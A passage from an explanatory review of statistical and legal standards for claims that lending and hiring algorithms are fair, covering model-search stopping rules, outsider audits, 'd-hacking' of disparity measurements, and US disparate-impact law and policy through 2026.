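Hays and colleagues tried the rule on their income, employment and mortgage data, using logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. They trained pools of 5,000 models to compare the rule's limit with the actual benefit of continuing. After about 60 models, the expected gain from one more was hundredths of a percentage point in every combination of dataset and method, and in several it was extremely small after fewer than ten. A firm following the rule would typically train tens of models more than necessary, because the rule allows for the possibility that any better model would have no disparity at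 all. A firm willing to assume that better models are rarer than worse ones could halve the limit.

Training about 4 million models for the final experiments cost an estimated $165, though a large lender's models would cost more. An outsider can also use the rule to examine a firm's decision to stop. If a firm stops after 61 models with a best score of 10 points, the outsider can calculate that the limit on the possible gain from one more model was still 1.1 points, and ask why a gain of that size was not worth another training run.

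A bank can use the stopping rule to decide when more searching is not worthwhile, but it still needs held-out data to test the chosen model's disparity. If all the bank's models had the same true disparity, it would be right to stop searching, but the chosen model would have scored lower than the others only by luck.

The guarantee also assumes that the selection effect, the amount by which the best score understates the true disparity, does not shrink on average as the search finds lower scores. If it did, the true disparity could be falling faster than the scores, and the firm might stop searching too soon.

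This assumption caused trouble in the experiments. When Hays and colleagues gave the rule the models' exact disparities, its limit almost never failed. When they measured disparities on samples, the limit should have failed in at most 5% of searches. On the employment data, it failed in 38% of searches with random forests and 48% with the Fairlearn version of the same method. On the mortgage data, the failure rate stayed below 5% for every method.

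Hays and colleagues blame their set-up, which used a limited pool of models to represent all possible ones, and expect the assumption to hold in practice. That is plausible, but they have not shown it on a real lender's models. Until someone does, a firm with a few thousand records should treat the 5% as a target.

### Checking a firm with fewer resources than it has

All these methods are easiest for the firm, which has the data, the computers and the model. An applicant who suspects that a less discriminatory model exists usually has none of these. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) shows how an outsider, without training a model of the same size, might estimate what the firm could have achieved.

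The method uses the Pareto frontier, the curve of the lowest possible prediction error at each level of disparity. If the firm's model is far from this curve, another model could match its error with less disparity. The outsider trains small models with a penalty for disparity, varies the strength of the penalty, and plots each model's error and disparity. The best points form the frontier for small models.

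Cen and colleagues derived a formula for the curve. In the formula, a larger model or more training data lowers the error by the same amount at every level of disparity. The outsider fits the formula to the small models, then plugs in the sizes of the firm's model and training data. The formula has seven unknown constants, so as few as seven small models could be enough. The firm would have to disclose the two sizes, some test data and a small sample of its training data, but not the model.

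The evidence so far comes from 10,000 synthetic cases generated by Cen and colleagues, who varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The predicted curves followed the observed ones closely, but the researchers used 100 penalty strengths with three runs each, far more than seven models. They also found that quite different constants could fit the same points, which matters a lot when an auditor extrapolates to a much larger model. They measured disparity as a gap in average predicted probabilities, which can differ from the gap in approval rates once a lender applies a cutoff.

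Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because an auditor will rarely find the best models and so will tend to underestimate how much the firm could improve. With a small test sample, the auditor can also overestimate the possible improvement, because the frontier runs through the lowest points on the plot and some of those will be low by luck. An auditor who wants to accuse a firm of overlooking a fairer model therefore has the same reason as the firm to measure the best candidates again on new data.

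## What the law asks of a fairness claim, and what it could ask

In discrimination cases, US courts expect careful statistics mainly from the plaintiff. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should face similar scrutiny.

### Who has to prove what

A plaintiff who alleges disparate impact must first make a sensible comparison. Comparing the people hired with the general population proves little if few people in that population are qualified for the job. The disparity must also be large enough to matter and statistically significant. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about promotion exams for firefighters, the Supreme Court called this a "threshold showing of a significant statistical disparity". The Court has never fixed a cut-off, and the lead opinion in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) declined to name a number of standard deviations that would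 always be enough. Finally, the plaintiff must identify the policy that caused the disparity, a requirement the Court stressed in *Inclusive Communities*, its 2015 housing decision.

These requirements protect firms from lawsuits over chance results. Black, Gillis and Hall point out that applicants have no such protection when a firm reports a low disparity that arose by chance. They concede that the traditional tests would not be enough, since none deals with a change in the applicants or the training data.

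The argument is persuasive, but courts could not simply apply the plaintiff's test to the firm, because a disparity can fail to reach statistical significance just because the sample is small. Suppose a bank tests its model on 550 men and 50 women and approves 60% of the men and 47% of the women. The 13-point gap is not significant at the usual 5% level, yet the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. If firms only had to show "no significant disparity", they would have an incentive to test on very few people.

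A firm should instead have to show that its gap is probably below some limit. Suppose a bank tests a model on 300 men and 300 women, and the model approves 54% of the men and 51% of the women. The four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to 10.8 points when the men's rate is 54%. If the bank tested only this model, it can be 95% confident that the true gap is below 9.7 points, so the model passes. If the model was the best of ten, a standard correction divides the 5% risk of error among the ten, which raises the upper bound to 13.5 points, and the model fails. The evidence therefore has to include the number of models the bank tried.

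### Robust performance without robust fairness

Black, Gillis and Hall looked for a requirement of this kind in the main federal AI policies of 2022 to 2024 and found none. They examined the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and a draft memorandum that applied the order to federal agencies.

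All four treated discrimination as an important risk, and some came close to addressing d-hacking. The White House wanted developers to keep testing for disparities after deployment, and NIST warned that people can game measurements of risk. But where officials demanded robustness, they meant robust performance or safety. NIST defined robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances and did not connect it to fairness. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) encouraged lenders to revalidate their credit models periodically to keep their "predictive ability". A lender could follow that advice and still miss a rise in disparity like the one in the Boston experiment, where logistic regression's disparity rose along with its accuracy.

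Black, Gillis and Hall point out that even the 40-page Blueprint, which discusses fairness audits in some detail, does not address d-hacking. Defenders of these policies could reply that such general documents leave the details to agencies, but Black, Gillis and Hall note that the drafters did include robust performance. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, so agencies no longer have its mandate to work out those details.

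### A duty to search

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) propose a legal duty for lenders, employers and landlords to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they deploy a model with a disparate impact. They argue that such an alternative almost always exists, but that developers who look only at performance are unlikely to find it.

Courts could require a firm to show, as part of its business justification, that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model. Lawmakers or regulators could also write this duty into new rules on algorithms. The case for putting the duty on firms is largely practical, because developers already train and compare many models, while a rejected applicant rarely has the data or computing power to do so. No court had addressed the question when Black, Koepke and colleagues wrote.

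A duty to search without a standard of proof would encourage d-hacking, because a firm could easily comply by training many models and reporting the lowest disparity. But a strict standard would often reject real improvements when the test sample is small. The bank in the earlier example tests its old and new models on the same 300 people per group. The standard error for the change in the gap is 2.6 points, so the bank must measure a reduction of at least 4.3 points to prove any reduction. If the new model cuts the gap by 3 points, the bank will fail to prove it about 70% of the time. With 3,000 people per group, it would succeed about 98% of the time.

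A small lender might decide that searching for a fairer model is not worth the effort, especially if the search leaves a record of disparities that a plaintiff could use. The law could avoid this by requiring less evidence when a firm chooses a model than when it advertises or defends the result. A firm could be required to adopt the model that looks fairest among equally accurate models of the same type, even if the improvement is unproven, but be allowed to claim a reduction in disparity only if held-out data supported it.

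Firms can also object that the search has no defined end, because however many models they train, a plaintiff might find a better one. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a less discriminatory rule exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. But they also proved that a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory rule. If the law counted only alternatives that were better by some minimum margin, the search would have an end. Real firms have only samples, so the stopping rule of Hays and colleagues is more directly useful to them.

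A related objection is that reducing disparity must reduce accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is unavoidable, using the usefulness score from their experiments. Suppose 800 of 1,000 men and 700 of 1,000 women would repay, and the score is the share of good applicants approved minus the share of bad applicants approved. A perfect model scores 1, and its approval rates for men and women differ by 10 percentage points. Closing that gap with the smallest loss in score means refusing 100 men who would repay, which lowers the score by 100/1,500, to 0.933. For any model that scores below 0.933, some rule has no gap and scores at least as high.

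Credit models usually score far lower. One participant in *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of the lending industry, gave 0.5 as an example of a model's score on an equivalent measure. The calculation shows that a trade-off is not mathematically inevitable, but it does not show that a developer could find the better rule using only the information on an application form.

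### When the plaintiff chooses the model

A plaintiff can also benefit from d-hacking. After a firm has used a model for a while, the plaintiff may obtain data on real applicants that the firm lacked when it chose the model. The new data show whom the model approved, but they are poorly suited to measuring its accuracy, because loans take years to repay and nobody finds out whether the refused applicants would have repaid. A court might therefore measure accuracy on the firm's original data and disparity on the new data.

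Laufer and colleagues' artificial rule, which has perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another, shows that a plaintiff could almost always meet this standard. No reasonable court would accept that rule, but a plaintiff could exploit the same weakness less obviously with a complex neural network. The court could not test the network on held-out data, because the plaintiff could have used all the available data to build it.

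Laufer and colleagues propose that an alternative should count as less discriminatory only if it is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the firm's model and to have a significantly lower disparity in selection rates. For two models of the same type, accuracy and disparity measured on representative data are usually a good basis for the projection. If the firm uses a simple logistic regression and the plaintiff offers a complex neural network, the court must also consider whether the network has overfitted. They give no formula for this, so much would depend on expert witnesses.

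Even an ordinary alternative can be an unfair basis for holding a firm liable. Suppose a bank has two models that look the same in its tests and picks one arbitrarily. A year later, data on real applicants suggest that the other model would have had a smaller gap. If the court uses these data, the bank could be liable even though its tests gave it no reason to prefer the other model. With 100 similar models to choose from, the plaintiff would almost certainly find one that looked better in hindsight.

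This complicates the proposal that firms log every model they try. A plaintiff could use the log to find rejected models and test them on the new data. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for rejecting such models, which matters here because a firm that feared its own log would have a reason to train fewer models.

Laufer and colleagues think the right data depend on the purpose of the case. The firm's original data are better for deciding whether it did something wrong, because it had no other data at the time. All the data are relevant to deciding which model it should use in future. They do not resolve the conflict between these aims. One solution would be for a court to order a change of model without awarding damages for a disparity the firm could not have foreseen.

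### The law in December 2026

Federal discrimination law does not specifically require a firm to show that a low disparity will hold for new applicants. Since 2025, the federal government has also been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 set the goal of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). This year's moves against the hiring guidelines, the credit regulation and the housing rule all fit that goal. But agencies cannot repeal statutes, so private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. It is disputed whether they can still sue over credit unrelated to housing, although Black, Bogen and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act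 as covering disparate impact.

The federal government objects that disparate-impact liability pushes firms to take race into account. The Justice Department gave this reason in June when it announced its legal opinion against the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines. The FTC made a similar argument when it gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. A firm that compares models by their racial disparities may therefore worry about being accused of disparate treatment.

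The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) also rejects the EEOC's regulations on validation studies, which employers use to show that a hiring test is related to the job. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, but Crowell & Moring expects its arguments to appear in future challenges to disparate-impact liability.

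States can still enforce their own laws, and some have addressed algorithms directly. Laufer and colleagues cite several official statements telling firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives, including January 2025 guidance from New Jersey's attorney general. California's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025, make the quality, recency and scope of a firm's anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim. A lawyer could use that language to challenge a result from a single lucky split of the data, although the regulations do not specify a statistical test.

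New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor reports selection rates and their ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The rules set no passing score and do not require confidence intervals or a count of the models the developer tried. Employers need a new audit every year, which may expose a false pass if the audit covers their own recent applicants. But an employer that has never used the tool may rely on data from other employers, whose applicants may be very different.

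### How lenders test their models

Lenders have run fair-lending programmes for decades, but Black, Bogen and colleagues were the first to study empirically how these programmes test for discrimination. They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team, and testing procedures were nearly universal.

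Firms' search methods varied widely because regulators had given little specific guidance. Most participants said their firms looked for alternatives by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few firms trained thousands of models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1 or 2% of the original. Others would accept no loss of performance. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing for models that used standard credit data. More thorough searches can reduce disparity more, but they also produce more candidate models, which increases the risk of d-hacking.

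Two common precautions against disparate treatment may also limit d-hacking. Many lenders keep demographic data from the people who build models and have a separate team test for fairness. This makes it harder to tune a model to the test, though developers complained that they were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. One lender gives its developers an automated bias estimator but limits how often they can use it, because it fears that someone could run it 150 times and infer the demographic data. The limit also gives developers fewer chances to find a model that scores low by luck.

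Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally lack self-reported race data and estimate race from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates can distort a measured disparity, and a larger sample will not necessarily fix the distortion.

Participants said that regular examinations by regulators drove their testing more than the threat of lawsuits did. Examiners can inspect a lender without suspecting it of discrimination, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. But examinations also encouraged firms to produce documents that justified their existing models. One engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator. Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, a newsletter article by a co-author of the study, calls the worst cases "compliance theater" but acknowledges that nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been without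 supervision.

An examiner would be in a good position to ask for a log of candidate models and a new test of the chosen one, but federal examiners are now unlikely to do so. Even before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its regulation, it announced that it would no longer conduct bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence.

The study did not include smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their firms too favourably. Interviews also cannot show whether the disparities lenders reported were similar among later applicants.

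### Are algorithms easier to challenge than people?

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits human decision-makers, though many legal scholars think discrimination law works badly for algorithms. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an investigator can run it again with different inputs. It is also a single process, whereas a company's hiring may depend on the separate judgments of thousands of managers.

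This last difference matters because a plaintiff has to identify a particular practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court found that the discretion of individual managers did not give the plaintiffs enough in common to sue as a group. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2025), by contrast, a federal court described an AI system for screening job applicants as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action.

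Kim and Eisler are right that plaintiffs who can get access to an algorithm can test it more easily than a manager's judgment. But they go too far in describing the resulting statistics as clean. A model that treats identical applications identically may still show a gap of 7 points in one sample and 23 in another. Someone also has to choose the sample, and a model can have a low disparity in one county and a high one in the next.

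Kim and Eisler attribute the shortage of successful cases to a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler propose three reforms: allowing testers to submit fictitious applications, requiring firms to report outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators a right to obtain aggregate results. Outcome reports would be especially useful against d-hacking because they would show a model's selection rates among real applicants after the firm had chosen it. But they would not establish that a better model existed, and a plaintiff could still use the data to pick an alternative in hindsight.

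Their model for outcome reporting is the EEO-1 form, on which larger employers have reported the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers since 1966. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose abolishing it, as Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The commission argued that it does not need the data to enforce discrimination law and that the burden of collecting them outweighs the benefit.
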